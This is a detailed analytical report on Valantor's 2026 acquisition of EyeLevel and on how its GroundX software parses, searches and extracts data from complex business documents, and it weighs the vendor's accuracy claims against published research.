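# Valantor's purchase of EyeLevel: running AI on sensitive documents in private and air-gapped systems

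## What Valantor bought and what the companies have disclosed

Valantor, a Denver company that sells AI technology and services to businesses in regulated industries, announced on 14 July 2026 that it had bought EyeLevel, which makes the software GroundX. GroundX extracts information from complicated documents, such as contracts, claims files and engineering drawings, so that AI systems can search it and use it to answer questions. An organisation can run GroundX inside its own systems, even on a network with no internet connection.

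Most of what is public about the deal comes from one press release. In it, Valantor (2026) describes EyeLevel as a wholly owned subsidiary, meaning Valantor owns all of its shares but EyeLevel remains a separate company. EyeLevel's founder, Ben Fletcher, is now Valantor's chief technology officer, under chief executive Patrick McCamley.

The announcement introduced two new product names, "Enterprise Visual Intelligence" for the whole platform and GroundX Studio for a set of tools for building applications on GroundX. The tools are aimed at programmers and at business staff who don't write code. It is hard to tell how much of the platform is new, because Valantor describes it as EyeLevel's document technology combined with its own "operational expertise" and names no software that Valantor itself contributed. Until the company shows otherwise, a prospective customer should probably think of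 the platform as GroundX with a new owner and a new set of tools.

Valantor acquired an operating business along with the software, but its size is uncertain. The release cites a European airline and a pet-healthcare company as users, without naming them, and mentions a partnership with the software company Red Hat. EyeLevel's home page, *GroundX transforms enterprise documents into enterprise data with 99% accuracy*, lists Air France/KLM and a veterinary service called AskVet among its customers, and advertises FraudX, an insurance-fraud detector built on GroundX. EyeLevel also claims more than 6,000 developers there. According to the company profile in AI Engineer's *EyeLevel.ai*, Valantor was reporting more than 7,000 in August 2026. EyeLevel's count includes people who are only testing the software, so neither number shows how many developers pay for it.

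### Why documents give AI trouble

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained on text and writes responses to questions and instructions. On its own, it can't answer questions about one insurer's claims from last spring, because its training text doesn't normally include them. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds the relevant passages in a document collection and gives them to the LLM along with the question. NVIDIA's *From RAG to Richness* traces the method to a paper that Facebook researchers published in spring 2020.

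RAG needs usable passages to retrieve, and these can be hard to extract from documents. A PDF is mostly a set of instructions for placing characters and lines on a page, and it often doesn't record which row and column a number belongs to. For example, a health policy might contain a small table with columns for "Individual" and "Family" and rows for "Deductible" and "Copay". A crude program that extracts the text might produce "Individual Family Deductible 500 1,000 Copay 20 40". A person could still work out the family deductible from this, but would be guessing if the table also had a blank cell, a heading that spans two columns and a footnote that changes one of the figures.

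Scans are worse because a scanned page is a picture and may contain no characters. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into characters, but it often loses the layout. On a form, the meaning of a tick depends on which box it is in. On an engineering drawing, the number 40 is the length of whichever part its line touches, so a list of the numbers alone is nearly useless. EyeLevel's home page lists other, more ordinary obstacles: old faxes, pages scanned sideways, and columns that a program reads across instead of down.

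The evidence for this problem doesn't depend on vendors' claims, though the problem is narrower than it was a few years ago. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can work from a picture of the page and so keep some of the layout that OCR loses. McCamley's statement that Valantor is focused on "the information those models can't see" therefore shouldn't be taken literally, because many models can process a page image if someone supplies it. It is harder to do this reliably over hundreds of thousands of pages, and on systems where the organisation is willing to send them.

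Because of that last condition, the companies' material uses several terms for where software runs. A private cloud is cloud computing that only one organisation uses and controls. On-premises software runs on machines in the organisation's own data centre. An air-gapped system has no network connection to the internet or any other outside system, so documents and software updates have to come in by some controlled route, such as a disk carried into the room. Valantor also mentions "sovereign infrastructure", which usually means computing that stays inside one country and under its laws.

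EyeLevel's *GroundX Hosting* offers air-gapped, on-premises and customer-cloud installation, as well as a managed cloud, in which EyeLevel handles the computing. A company on the managed cloud sends its documents to someone else. Since a customer may have used that version, its success with GroundX is not, by itself, evidence that the software works as well in isolation.

### EyeLevel before the sale

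EyeLevel started out selling advertisements inside chatbots. MarTech's *Eyelevel.ai launches contextual ad platform for chatbots* describes software that monitored people's conversations with publishers' chatbots for key phrases and inserted an offer when one came up. If someone chatting with a travel company's bot about a trip to London mentioned needing an umbrella, EyeLevel could show umbrellas for sale. At the time, the company claimed more than 45 advertisers and a network of over 1,700 chat applications.

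Sources disagree on when EyeLevel was founded. According to EyeLevel's *about us* page, the founders saw large language models coming in 2019 and started the company then. Stanford CodeX's *EyeLevel.ai*, an entry in a legal-technology index at Stanford University, gives 2018, which looks right. Product Hunt's *EyeLevel.ai*, a listing on a website where companies announce new products, dates the first launch to 4 October 2018, and DBTA's *Eyelevel.ai Unveils Conversational Marketing Platform* places the company in the 2018 winter group at SkyDeck, the start-up accelerator of the University of California, Berkeley. Part of the business may be older. Product Hunt's *cashbot.ai* gives a launch date of July 2017 for Cashbot, a service for making money from chatbots. The service later took the EyeLevel name, as Ludwig told its users in *Eyelevel for Publishers*. It is unclear whether EyeLevel's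 founders had created Cashbot or took it over.

None of this would matter much if the company's current account didn't run the periods together. The release mentions SkyDeck and "more than five years" of work on visually complex information in the same sentence, and a reader could easily conclude that the accelerator had backed a document-reading company. What SkyDeck backed was the advertising product. The public record of the change of business goes roughly like this:

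- October 2018: EyeLevel launches as a marketing service for chat.
- October 2019: Cashbot relaunches as EyeLevel's service for chatbot publishers.
- October 2021: EyeLevel launches Chat Essential, which turns a web address into an AI assistant.
- March 2024: Coresight Research's *Innovator Profile* (2024) presents EyeLevel as "truth serum for AI", a tool for building applications free of made-up answers.

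Five years before July 2026 is July 2021, a few months before Chat Essential appeared. Chat Essential, which turns a web page into an assistant, could plausibly have led to a tool that does the same with documents, so the claim of five years may well be fair if it counts from there. But the documents business did not appear in public until 2024.

DBTA reported that EyeLevel raised $2 million in a seed round (a start-up's first substantial outside investment) led by the venture firm Birchmere, with Strawberry Creek Ventures, Inspiration Ventures and SkyDeck taking part. In April 2019, Retail TouchPoints' *Eyelevel.ai Launches Natural Sounding, Contextually Driven Adbots* described the round as recent. Stanford CodeX, which last reviewed its entry in July 2026, also gives total funding of $2 million. Either EyeLevel raised nothing more in seven years and lived on its revenue, or it raised money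 that CodeX missed. The difference matters in judging the company, and a due-diligence team could easily ask which is true.

EyeLevel says its "veterans of IBM Watson", IBM's AI brand, have worked on chip design for quantum computing at IBM Research, consumer AI at Watson, and a conversational forecasting service for The Weather Channel that two million people used each day. The company's page names three co-founders: Fletcher, who has a doctorate in physics; Neil Katz, who led product and content at Watson's weather division; and Olivier Katz, who handles customers. It doesn't list Ryan Begley, whom both DBTA and MarTech quoted as a co-founder at the time of the advertising launch. The release gives a new post only for Fletcher and doesn't specify what Neil and Olivier Katz will do. Buyers of the software may want to ask, since a small vendor's product can depend heavily on a few people.

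Valantor states that members of the founding team earned 21 patents during their careers at IBM, in AI, machine learning, knowledge systems and document understanding. EyeLevel's page credits 21 patents to Fletcher alone. The matching number suggests that these are the same patents, though neither company lists them. IBM probably owns them, since employers normally own what their employees invent at work, and the release doesn't include them among the things Valantor bought. Cuspera's *Eyelevel.ai Overview*, a software-comparison page, nevertheless describes GroundX as "backed by 21 patents". The patents are evidence of the founders' experience, but no one has shown that they give GroundX any legal protection. It is also unclear how many of them concern documents, since Fletcher's own biography mentions quantum chips and mobile networking as well as AI.

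### Valantor, and the terms of the deal

Much less is public about Valantor than about EyeLevel. The release calls Valantor "the Enterprise Visual Intelligence Company" and refers to its "growing portfolio of AI technologies and services", but identifies only EyeLevel as part of that portfolio. It doesn't give Valantor's owners, investors, founding date, revenue, number of staff or any earlier name. The only press contact listed is an agency acting for EyeLevel.

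Valantor could be a new company set up to buy EyeLevel and perhaps others after it. It could equally be an older consulting business under a new name, which would fit the talk of operational expertise. The public evidence is too thin to tell which. Colorado's public business register would be an easy place to start looking for the founding date, though such registers often don't list owners.

The Org's *Patrick McCamley* profiles a Denver man of that name who was president and chief commercial officer at Arcadia, ran strategy and corporate development at Crius Energy, and was a partner at Skyline Partners International. The profile doesn't mention Valantor, so only the name and city suggest that he is Valantor's chief executive. If he is the same person, his background is in energy and deal-making, and Fletcher has most of the company's technical knowledge. That would fit AI Engineer's description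 of their jobs, in which McCamley leads strategy and commercialisation.

The release omits the price, whether Valantor paid in cash or shares, whether part of the payment depends on later results, and how long Fletcher has agreed to stay. Private companies in the United States generally don't have to publish these terms, and the release carries no stock-market symbol, which suggests that Valantor is private. When the file-storage company Box bought Alphamoon, a small Polish firm in the same line of work, the two companies didn't disclose the price either, according to bdtechtube's *Box adds crucial piece to its AI platform with Alphamoon acquisition* (2025).

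Purchases of this kind have been common lately. Coupa, which makes software for managing company spending, bought the document-processing firm Rossum in May 2026 (Orrick, *Rossum, Leader in AI Document Processing, Acquired by Coupa*, 2026). On the day of Valantor's announcement, another vendor, Whitevision, announced its fifth acquisition in two years (IDM, *Whitevision Acquires UK's Documation*, 2026). So other buyers also think document-reading software is worth owning. These deals don't show the price of EyeLevel, or whether Valantor has the money to support the product for the five or ten years that a bank or hospital might want to run it.

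Several news articles cover the deal, but most don't independently confirm it. *Valantor buys EyeLevel to launch visual intelligence* (Mitchell, 2026) closely follows the press release, including its quotations and customer results. It adds a list of sectors that often need isolated systems (banking, insurance, energy, telecoms and construction) and an unsourced remark that many organisations can build prototypes but struggle to put them into routine use. The same article also ran on two other websites, CFOtech UK and SecurityBrief Asia.

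### The "data comprehension gap"

Valantor's case for the purchase rests on a phrase of its own, the "data comprehension gap". The company defines it as the distance between the knowledge an organisation possesses and the part of that knowledge that AI systems can "effectively access, understand and use". Put in order, the argument goes:

1. An organisation's most valuable knowledge sits in private documents and records, and not on the public internet.
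2. AI systems can't read those documents reliably.
3. The organisation can't send the documents elsewhere without giving up security.
4. Therefore the AI has to come to the data.

EyeLevel was making a version of this argument before Valantor bought the company. Red Hat's *Build Secure, Accurate RAG for Regulated Industries with GroundX on OpenShift*, in its software catalogue, opens with the claim that the world's most important information isn't on the public internet and never will be.

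It is hard to deny that private files hold valuable knowledge, but hard to measure whether they hold the "most valuable" knowledge, because that phrase has no unit. An organisation can still check a narrower version of the claim by collecting a few hundred questions that its staff asked last month and counting how many need an internal document to answer.

The claim about unreliable reading is the one that tests can settle, by comparing a system's answers about real documents with those of a person who knows the material. In *GroundX for RAG*, EyeLevel goes further and calls badly processed documents the largest cause of hallucination (an LLM's confident but false answers) in RAG applications. An organisation can check this for its own documents by tracing each wrong answer back to its cause. The software may have garbled a table when it first processed the file, stored the table correctly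 but retrieved the wrong page, or retrieved the right page, which the LLM then misread. If most of the failures are garbled tables, EyeLevel is right about that collection and a better document reader will help a lot. If most are wrong pages, the money would be better spent on search. EyeLevel presents the claim as a selling point and gives no such count alongside it.

Whether the documents can leave is mostly a question for lawyers and security staff. Documents on a classified government network cannot. Many regulated firms can generally let theirs leave under the right contract, and they already keep sensitive records with outside cloud providers. EyeLevel offers a managed cloud because some customers are willing to let their documents leave. Valantor's third step is therefore true only of some buyers, and a buyer should find out whether it applies to them before paying extra for isolation.

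The conclusion also assumes, though the companies don't say so, that the AI brought to the data is good enough. An organisation that keeps everything inside an air-gapped room can use only the models it can install there, and those may be weaker than the best ones available over the internet. It could test how much weaker they are, and whether that matters for looking up a deductible, by running non-sensitive documents through both setups and comparing the results.

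Valantor presents the gap as the reason that companies struggle to get value from AI. Fletcher, who has a document reader to sell, says in the release that enterprise AI fails "when organizations can't trust the information those models are using". That may be true of a particular insurer with forty years of scanned claims, but it is a guess as a general account of why company AI projects fail. Unreadable documents could be part of why a project disappoints, but so could cost, staff who don't use the AI, or tools that save time without saving money. The release gives no evidence for telling these causes apart.

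## How GroundX turns documents into answers

GroundX does most of its processing before anyone asks a question. When an organisation uploads a document, the software finds the paragraphs, tables and figures on each page, rewrites them as text with some of their context, and stores the results. When someone later asks a question, the retrieval step of RAG searches those rewritten pieces. The LLM usually receives another model's description of the page instead of the page itself, so a mistake in the description will probably turn up in the answer.

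Take page 14 of an imaginary insurer's annual report for 2025. A paragraph at the top explains that the regional figures below are in thousands of dollars, and that the figures for 2025 leave out storm claims. There is a photograph in the middle. At the foot is a table of claims paid:

| Region | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 4,200 | 3,900 |
| South | 2,100 | 2,650 |
| Total | 6,300 | 6,550 |

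An employee asks, "How much did we pay in claims in the North in 2025?" The right answer is $3.9 million, excluding storm claims. A program that found only the table might answer "$3,900", and a reader who guessed that the figure was in thousands still wouldn't know that it excludes storm claims. EyeLevel's *GroundX for Extraction* describes a similar page, with a financial table at the bottom and the text explaining it at the top.

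### Finding the regions

GroundX first runs a vision model on an image of the page. The model draws a box around each element and labels the box as a paragraph, table or figure. On page 14 it should draw three boxes.

EyeLevel says it fine-tuned its models (trained them further on examples of a particular kind) on nearly a million pages of business documents. Fletcher said in a talk that it was millions of documents, according to the write-up in AI Engineer's *EyeLevel Launch* (2024). A million pages can't hold several million documents, so either the figures describe different things or one is wrong. For a buyer, the mix of pages probably matters more than the number, because a model trained mostly on invoices and tax guides may do badly on wiring diagrams from the 1970s. EyeLevel offers to fine-tune the model on a customer's own documents, which could help. Its claim to have the only vision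 model that allows this is wrong, since anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight vision-language model.

The worst mistake at this step is to miss a region entirely. If the model doesn't draw a box around the table, the search can't find it, and the LLM may well answer that the report doesn't give regional claims. The error then looks like a gap in the insurer's records, so people may not think to check.

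This may have happened in one of EyeLevel's own tests. In *World's Most Accurate RAG?*, EyeLevel engineer Daniel Warfield (2024) describes asking three systems whether "Telcos" were an example of open data or open finance. A figure in one of the documents had the label "Telcos" inside its "Open Data" section. GroundX answered that the excerpts didn't explicitly mention telcos, then added some general remarks about telecoms data. The answer doesn't show whether the software missed the label or stored it and then retrieved something else. One could find out by looking for "Telcos" in the figure's entry in X-Ray, EyeLevel's record of how GroundX processed each document.

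Smaller errors are harder to spot. A box can cut off the last row of a table or enclose two neighbouring tables as one. Tables that continue onto a second page are especially worth checking, because the column headings often appear only on the first. GroundX allows one object to span several pages, so it can in principle keep such a table together.

### Turning each region into text

Each box then goes to a process suited to its type. For a paragraph, the main job is to read the characters correctly. For a table or figure, a vision-language model writes two descriptions. One is in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values so that programs can use them. The other is a "narrative" in ordinary sentences.

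GroundX uses OCR, although EyeLevel advertises that this pipeline has "No OCR layer". EyeLevel's *GroundX Ingest for Parsing* lists OCR as the step that extracts text, and an earlier version of the guide promoted "Advanced OCR processes". The advertisement is fair only if it means that customers don't have to set up a separate OCR product, and that GroundX keeps the layout that plain OCR discards. EyeLevel's *Ingest Tutorial* describes two levels of processing. The basic level consists only of text extraction or OCR and simple chunking (cutting the text into pieces). The full level, which is the default, adds the model-based steps. Anyone testing the software should check which level they are using, because the basic one leaves out most of what EyeLevel is selling.

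EyeLevel's website shows the descriptions for a real figure, a Walmart flow chart about testing packages. One box in the chart contains a yes-or-no question about whether an item ships "LTL" (less-than-truckload), meaning that it shares a lorry with other companies' goods. In the JSON, "yes" leads to a FedEx test and "no" leads to a test called ISTA 3B. In the narrative, the question leads only to "either" test, so an LLM given only the narrative would have to guess which answer leads to which test.

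The JSON may also be wrong. ISTA, the packaging-test association, designed its 3B test for less-than-truckload freight, so one would expect "yes" to lead to that test. Walmart may have drawn the chart that way, or the model may have swapped the two branches. A reader would have to check the original chart to find out, because both descriptions sound sensible.

Errors in reading tables are also hard to notice, because a wrong number that appears on the page is much more convincing than an invented one. Suppose the insurer's designer had put a merged cell reading "Claims paid" above both years. A model that lines up the cells badly could swap the 2024 and 2025 figures. The North would then get $4.2 million for 2025, and both columns would still add up. Warfield gives an example of this type of error from LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit for building RAG systems. Asked for the cost of capital for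 private equity funds, it gave a range that, according to Warfield, came from the right diagram but belonged to something else.

### Adding the context

In the last stage of ingest, GroundX compares each piece with the pieces around it and with a summary of the whole document. On page 14, this stage should copy the unit and the storm exclusion from the top paragraph into the table's description. EyeLevel calls the result a semantic object.

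According to AI Engineer's account of the talk, a semantic object holds the original passage, generated information about where it came from, and two rewrites, one for finding the passage and one for writing answers. In the account's example, a gardening book's chapter on seedlings contains the sentence "Water them daily." On its own, that sentence won't match a search for "seedlings," and an LLM can't determine what "them" refers to. The search version can start with the chapter title, and the answer version can be a full sentence about watering seedlings.

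The context pass can also add a false statement to a table that the software read correctly. If the insurer's report discusses the storms of 2025 at length, a model working from a summary of those chapters could easily write that the regional figures include storm damage when they exclude it. The finished text doesn't show which words came from the page and which the model added.

In EyeLevel's *Search Tutorial*, the sample record for a table about commuting has a section summary that begins "Given a row from the provided TSV table", which reads like part of the model's instructions. This does no harm there, but it suggests that generated text goes into the collection without anyone reading it first, and nobody could read it all in a collection of hundreds of thousands of pages.

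In a private installation, these models run on the customer's machines. EyeLevel's *GroundX On-Prem on OpenShift* lists three services that need graphics processors: layout, summary and ranker. Judging by their names, they find the regions, write the descriptions and reorder the search results. So a weaker local model can worsen the descriptions as well as the final answers, unless the customer uses a different model to write the descriptions.

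### The record for one table

GroundX saves its analysis of each document in an X-Ray file, separately from the search database. A shortened record for the table on page 14 might look like this, with EyeLevel's field names and invented contents.

```json
{
  "contentType": ["table"],
  "boundingBoxes": [{
    "pageNumber": 14,
    "topLeftX": 150, "topLeftY": 1500,
    "bottomRightX": 1550, "bottomRightY": 2000
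  }],
  "text": "Region 2024 2025 North 4,200 3,900 South 2,100 ...",
  "json": [
    {"title": "Regional claims"},
    {"region": "North", "2024": 4200, "2025": 3900},
    {"region": "South", "2024": 2100, "2025": 2650}
  ],
  "narrative": ["The insurer paid $3.9 million in claims in the North in 2025, excluding storm claims ..."],
  "sectionSummary": "Claims by region, in thousands of dollars. The 2025 figures exclude storm claims."
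}
```

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| contentType | Whether the object is a paragraph, table or figure |
| boundingBoxes | Where the object sits on the page, so that an application can highlight it |
| text | The extracted characters before any model rewrote them |
| json | The table or figure as data, for programs and LLMs |
| narrative | The table or figure in sentences, for LLMs |
| sectionSummary | What the surrounding section is about |

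A full record also has a version of the text rewritten for answering questions (suggestedText) and a link to a cropped picture of each table or figure. The file also includes a summary and keywords for the whole document.

The raw text and the picture are the most useful fields for checking, because the other descriptions come from a model. The raw text is usually empty for figures, so a reviewer has only the picture to compare with. The first entry under "json" describes the table and isn't a row of data. In the invented record, the JSON has the number 3900 but the unit appears only in the narrative and the summary, so a program that took its numbers from the JSON alone would report claims of $3,900.

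### Searching for the right passage

Now the employee asks about the North. According to EyeLevel's *API Concepts*, which documents the current product, GroundX uses OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, to match the question against the stored objects by keywords and by vectors. A reranker then scores the candidates, and GroundX combines both sets of scores to order the results.

Keyword search looks for passages that contain the words in the question and gives more weight to rare words. It works well for part numbers, names and years, but badly when the question and the document use different words, for instance when an employee asks about "payouts" and the report has only "claims paid".

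Vector search deals with that problem. An embedding model turns each passage and the question into lists of numbers, called vectors. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. OpenSearch gives the example of "optimizing cloud infrastructure" and "improving cloud system performance", which have similar vectors although they share only one word.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. You multiply the two lists together number by number, add up the results, and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

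cosine similarity = (q · p) / (length of q × length of p)

A vector's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. A result of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Suppose an embedding model used only three numbers and gave the employee's question the vector (2, 1, 2), which has a length of 3.

| Passage | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
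|---|---|---|---|
| Claims table, 2025 report | (2, 2, 1) | 8 / (3 × 3) | 0.89 |
| Claims table, 2024 report | (6, 2, 3) | 20 / (3 × 7) | 0.95 |
| Canteen menu | (1, 2, −2) | 0 / (3 × 3) | 0 |

The search rejects the menu but ranks last year's table above this year's. Real embedding models use many more numbers (the one in Warfield's tests produces 1,536) and can still make this mistake, because a company's annual reports have nearly the same wording each year. Warfield blames this kind of superficial similarity for failures in his test on tax guides, where passages about tax rates all look similar.

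Combining the two kinds of search can help. Last year's table covers only 2023 and 2024, so a keyword match on "2025" could rank the 2025 table above it. The reranker could also move the 2025 table up, but only if the table is already on the list of candidates. EyeLevel recommends searching no more than about four buckets (its name for collections of documents) at once, because the reranker processes a limited number of candidates, divided among the buckets.

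If the wrong table still ranks first, the LLM may answer "$4.2 million", the correct figure for 2024, and cite a real page of an annual report. To catch the error, a user would have to notice the source's date, while a tester can open EyeLevel's retrieval viewer and see what the search returned before it reached the LLM. For collections with many near-duplicates, the safest remedy is a filter. If someone has stored the year with each document, GroundX can exclude documents from all other years before it searches. Putting the year in EyeLevel's separate field for extra search data won't exclude last year's report, because that field affects only the ranking.

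GroundX automatically rewrites any question longer than 30 words as keywords. If the question has several conditions, the rewrite could drop one, such as "but not including claims that we later recovered from a reinsurer".

### Does GroundX use vectors?

EyeLevel has given incompatible accounts of this. Warfield (2024), in *Do Vector Databases Lose Accuracy at Scale?*, wrote of GroundX that "There are no vectors used in this approach." He thought this was the likely reason it handled large collections better than its rivals. His theory was that embedding models crowd the passages of a very large collection so closely together that distance is little use for telling them apart. Fletcher's talk in the same year also described a design without a vector database.

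By contrast, *GroundX On-Prem/On-Cloud Kubernetes Infrastructure As Code*, the introduction to EyeLevel's code repository, describes a combination of text and vector search, as do the company's website and *API Concepts*. Because *API Concepts* is the current technical documentation, it is the best guide to the present product, which does use vectors.

The simplest explanation is that EyeLevel changed the design after the 2024 study, although it hasn't published a date for the change. Some older material is still available, including EyeLevel's guide *In-Depth Exploration of GroundX Search*, which contrasts GroundX with other companies' "vectorized searches" and the hallucinations they supposedly cause. The website also mentions a third method, "micro graph search", that isn't in *API Concepts*. A buyer should ask what it is and whether the version on offer includes it.

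This difference matters because EyeLevel's website still advertises the scaling study's results on the same page as the hybrid search. If Warfield's description was right, the study tested a search engine that worked differently. Its results might still hold for the hybrid search, but his explanation for them no longer applies.

### From passages to an answer

GroundX joins the best passages into one block of text, and the customer's application sends that block and the question to an LLM of the customer's choice. Red Hat lists OpenAI's and Google's models as compatible, as well as Llama and Mistral, which an organisation can run itself.

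Even with the right passage, the LLM can give a wrong answer. The *Search Tutorial* uses the example question "How many workers walk to work in the Bay Area?" The top result is a table from the California Department of Public Health, and GroundX's rewrite of it gives 81,737 of 3,202,761 workers, or 2.55%, in 2008–2010. However, the table counts only people who walk for at least ten minutes a day, and the question was about everyone who walks to work. The rewrite includes that condition, so the LLM can point out the mismatch. But it might just answer "81,737", and most users wouldn't know that the figure leaves out people with shorter walks.

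Each search result also includes the source file's address, the page number, the box coordinates and, for tables and figures, the cropped picture. An application can use these to show an answer with its source, but it has to be written to do so. The tutorial's code passes only the joined text to the LLM. In the sample, that text includes the title and publisher but no page number, so the LLM couldn't cite the page. For people who use GroundX through an AI agent, EyeLevel's *Use GroundX With Your Agent* recommends asking for the exact passages or the sources.

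Developers who want to highlight the source on the page should test the coordinates early. EyeLevel describes them as pixels, but in the sample they would confine the table to the top left corner of a page 1,700 pixels wide. They look more like points, the unit that PDFs use, though the example may just be careless. *ViDoRe V3* (2026), a public benchmark of 26,000 pages, provides independent material for such a test because it includes boxes around the evidence for each question.

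A source reference shows where GroundX found the object, but doesn't guarantee that the stored description matches it. If the software had swapped the two years on page 14, the answer would be wrong but would still link to the right table. A user who opened the table would see the error at once.

### Extracting chosen fields

Some customers want the same few facts from every document rather than answers to questions. A company that handles thousands of electricity bills, for example, wants those facts in a form its accounting software can load. GroundX produces this data through what EyeLevel calls an extraction workflow.

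The customer writes a configuration file that lists the fields to extract. EyeLevel's *Extract Data from Documents* uses a utility bill as its example, with fields for the account number, due date, total amount due and service address. Each field needs a description, up to three labels likely to appear beside it (such as "Total Amount Due"), instructions for choosing and formatting the value, and a data type. GroundX then returns the values as JSON, such as a due date of 2026-06-30 and an amount of 128.55.

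The software can look for a field in each small piece of the document, so it may find several candidate values. A bill might have one amount on the front page, another on the payment slip and last month's balance in between. A "reconcile" task combines the candidates, a "qa" task checks them and a "save" task writes the result. EyeLevel warns that a label helps locate a value but doesn't prove the value beside it is right. If the configuration is vague, last month's balance can end up in the accounts as this month's bill.

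On a bill with several meters, GroundX has to work out which mentions refer to the same meter. Because OCR confuses certain characters, the software treats 0 and O as the same when it compares records, along with 8 and B, and 1, I and L. This lets it match many numbers that were misread, but it also means that meters "A18" and "AIB" count as a match. If the meter number is the only identifying field, GroundX could merge two real meters and return four meters from a bill that lists five. Adding the service address as another identifying field would help when the meters are at different addresses.

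On its website, EyeLevel describes this process as "around ten specialized agents" working on each document. An agent here seems to mean a model with its own task and instructions. Some agents compare each extracted item with nearby content and repair errors. The documentation doesn't list ten agents, but it supports the general idea, since customers can rewrite the prompt for a step, send the step to a different LLM or disable it.

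Such checks can catch some errors. If the software misread the North's 3,900 as 8,900, the column would no longer add up to 6,550, and a checking agent could notice. If it swapped the two years, both columns would still add up, and comparing the table with the surrounding text would probably reveal nothing. An agent would have to look at the picture of the page again to find that mistake, and EyeLevel doesn't make clear whether its agents do. A repair can also introduce an error, for example by "correcting" an unusual figure that was true.

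The website also says that a utility-bill company no longer needs human review, and promises "no format-specific configuration at all". The documentation is more cautious and more believable. It tells customers to compare the output with answers that someone has reviewed, and to add the exact labels from their documents when the software misses a field. So even if the finished system runs without reviewers, customers should expect to need people who know the documents during setup.

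### Keeping the page as a picture

GroundX writes its description of a table before anyone asks a question about it, so the description may leave out details that someone later needs. If an employee asks which figures on page 14 are in bold, and the description doesn't include that, no search will find it. *AgenticOCR* (2026) makes the same criticism of document parsers in general, calling them "fundamentally static" even though the best now score 90–95% on a standard parsing test. Researchers have been working on two ways around the problem, both of which keep the page as an image.

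One approach is to search the page images directly. A vision-language model turns each page image and the question into vectors of the same kind. The search returns the pages whose vectors are closest to the question's, and a second model reads those pages as images. *AgenticOCR* traces the idea to two earlier systems, ColPali and VisRAG. *DR Pixel* (2026) uses it for an agent that does research over many pages, on the grounds that later steps can't recover what the parser discarded.

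This would work well on page 14. The table arrives with the paragraph above it, so the model that writes the answer receives both the unit and the storm exclusion, and no context pass is needed. It would work less well if the explanation were on page 3. *CMDR* (2026) notes that page-image search usually processes each page separately and handles connections between pages poorly. GroundX's document summary could carry the exclusion from page 3 to page 14, if the model that wrote the summary included it.

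Other designs fall in between. *Scaling Beyond Context* (2025), a survey, distinguishes systems that retrieve whole pages from those that retrieve single elements such as tables. GroundX retrieves elements, but searches for them through text. *When Visually Rich Documents Meet Multi-Vector Retrieval for Region-level Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also works with regions of the page, but makes a vector from each region's image instead of rewriting the region as text. Its method did better on average than the other compact methods it was compared with, though not on every collection.

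The other approach is to skip the search and give the whole document to a multimodal model. For a ten-page contract, few methods are simpler. It gets expensive and unreliable as documents grow, and it doesn't help when the answer could be in any of 100,000 files.

*An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (Ak, Mohta and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, compared these options. On a collection of 135 varied PDFs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a model from 2025) scored 48% when it received the extracted text of the whole document, 52% with the PDF itself, and 53% with the five most relevant pages as images. The five pages took about a tenth as much input as the PDF. Across two collections, the best image search method put a page with evidence in its top five for 91% of answerable questions, compared with 82% for the best text search method. On a collection of longer documents, sending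 the PDF worked poorly because many of the files exceeded the provider's limits and the requests failed.

Questions about tables in the first collection were an exception that favors GroundX, because text from a parser that preserved the layout did as well as images or better. Tables are a large part of what EyeLevel's customers want to read, so the case for converting them to text looks stronger than the case for converting diagrams.

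*Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2026), a study at the software company ServiceNow, found the same general advantage for images. It gave four commercial models whole documents of up to 50 pages. On the company's support articles, the models averaged 70% with page images and 63% with OCR text, though answers from images were slower and more expensive. But on roughly a fifth to a quarter of questions, only one format produced a correct answer, and sometimes that was text.

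Neither team tested GroundX, and their experiments used extracted text without GroundX's narratives and added context. The closest thing to a test of these additions is *TSG Suggester* (2026), which recommends troubleshooting guides to engineers during cloud outages. It used a vision-language model to caption the guides' images and added the captions to the searchable text, which made search substantially worse. GroundX might avoid this problem because it stores each figure as a separate object with its own context, but a buyer with many diagrams should test it with and without the generated descriptions.

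A customer can use text and pictures together. The best-scoring system that Ak and colleagues built was an agent that could search the extracted text, open chosen pages as images, and fetch a table as a picture together with its structured text. On the 135 PDFs it scored 62.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 61.6% with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model that an organisation could run in an isolated system. With smaller Qwen models it did worse than sending all the page images, so the better method would depend on the hardware available.

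GroundX already keeps the page images and cropped tables, and returns links to them with its search results. So a customer could let GroundX find page 14 through its text, then send the page image to a vision-language model with the question. If the stored description had swapped the two years, the image would still show the model the original column headings.

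## Checking the accuracy claims and running your own test

EyeLevel and Valantor advertise accuracy figures for GroundX of between 96% and 99%. These come from EyeLevel's own experiments and from customer results that EyeLevel has written up. EyeLevel described the experiments in enough detail for a reader to check most of the arithmetic, but they support a narrower claim, that in 2024 GroundX read difficult business documents much better than two popular toolkits that nobody had tuned. It is much less clear how GroundX compares with the tools a buyer could use at the end of 2026.

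### The Deloitte test

EyeLevel's 97.83% figure comes from the October 2024 comparison in which GroundX missed the question about telcos. Warfield loaded 1,146 pages of public PDFs from Deloitte, the accounting and tax firm, into GroundX, LlamaIndex, and LangChain (another toolkit for building LLM applications) paired with the Pinecone vector database. He asked each system the same 92 questions, split about evenly between text, tables and figures. GPT-4 wrote the final answers for all three, so the differences should come from how each system read and searched the documents.

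Warfield published percentages for each type of question. Only whole questions can be right or wrong, so it is easy to work back to the counts:

| System | Figures (31) | Tables (30) | Text (31) | All (92) | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundX | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 97.8% |
| LangChain/Pinecone | 21 | 12 | 26 | 59 | 64.1% |
| LlamaIndex | 7 | 16 | 18 | 41 | 44.6% |

EyeLevel advertises this result as beating the two rivals by 53% and 120%. Those are relative figures (90 is 53% more than 59). GroundX led by 34 and 53 percentage points.

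The test had only 92 questions, so the 95% interval, roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the result, runs from about 92% to 99%. A system that was really 93% accurate on questions like these would answer 90 or more correctly about one time in 25. But the lead over LangChain is too big to be luck, because the interval for LangChain's 59 correct answers is only about 54% to 73%.

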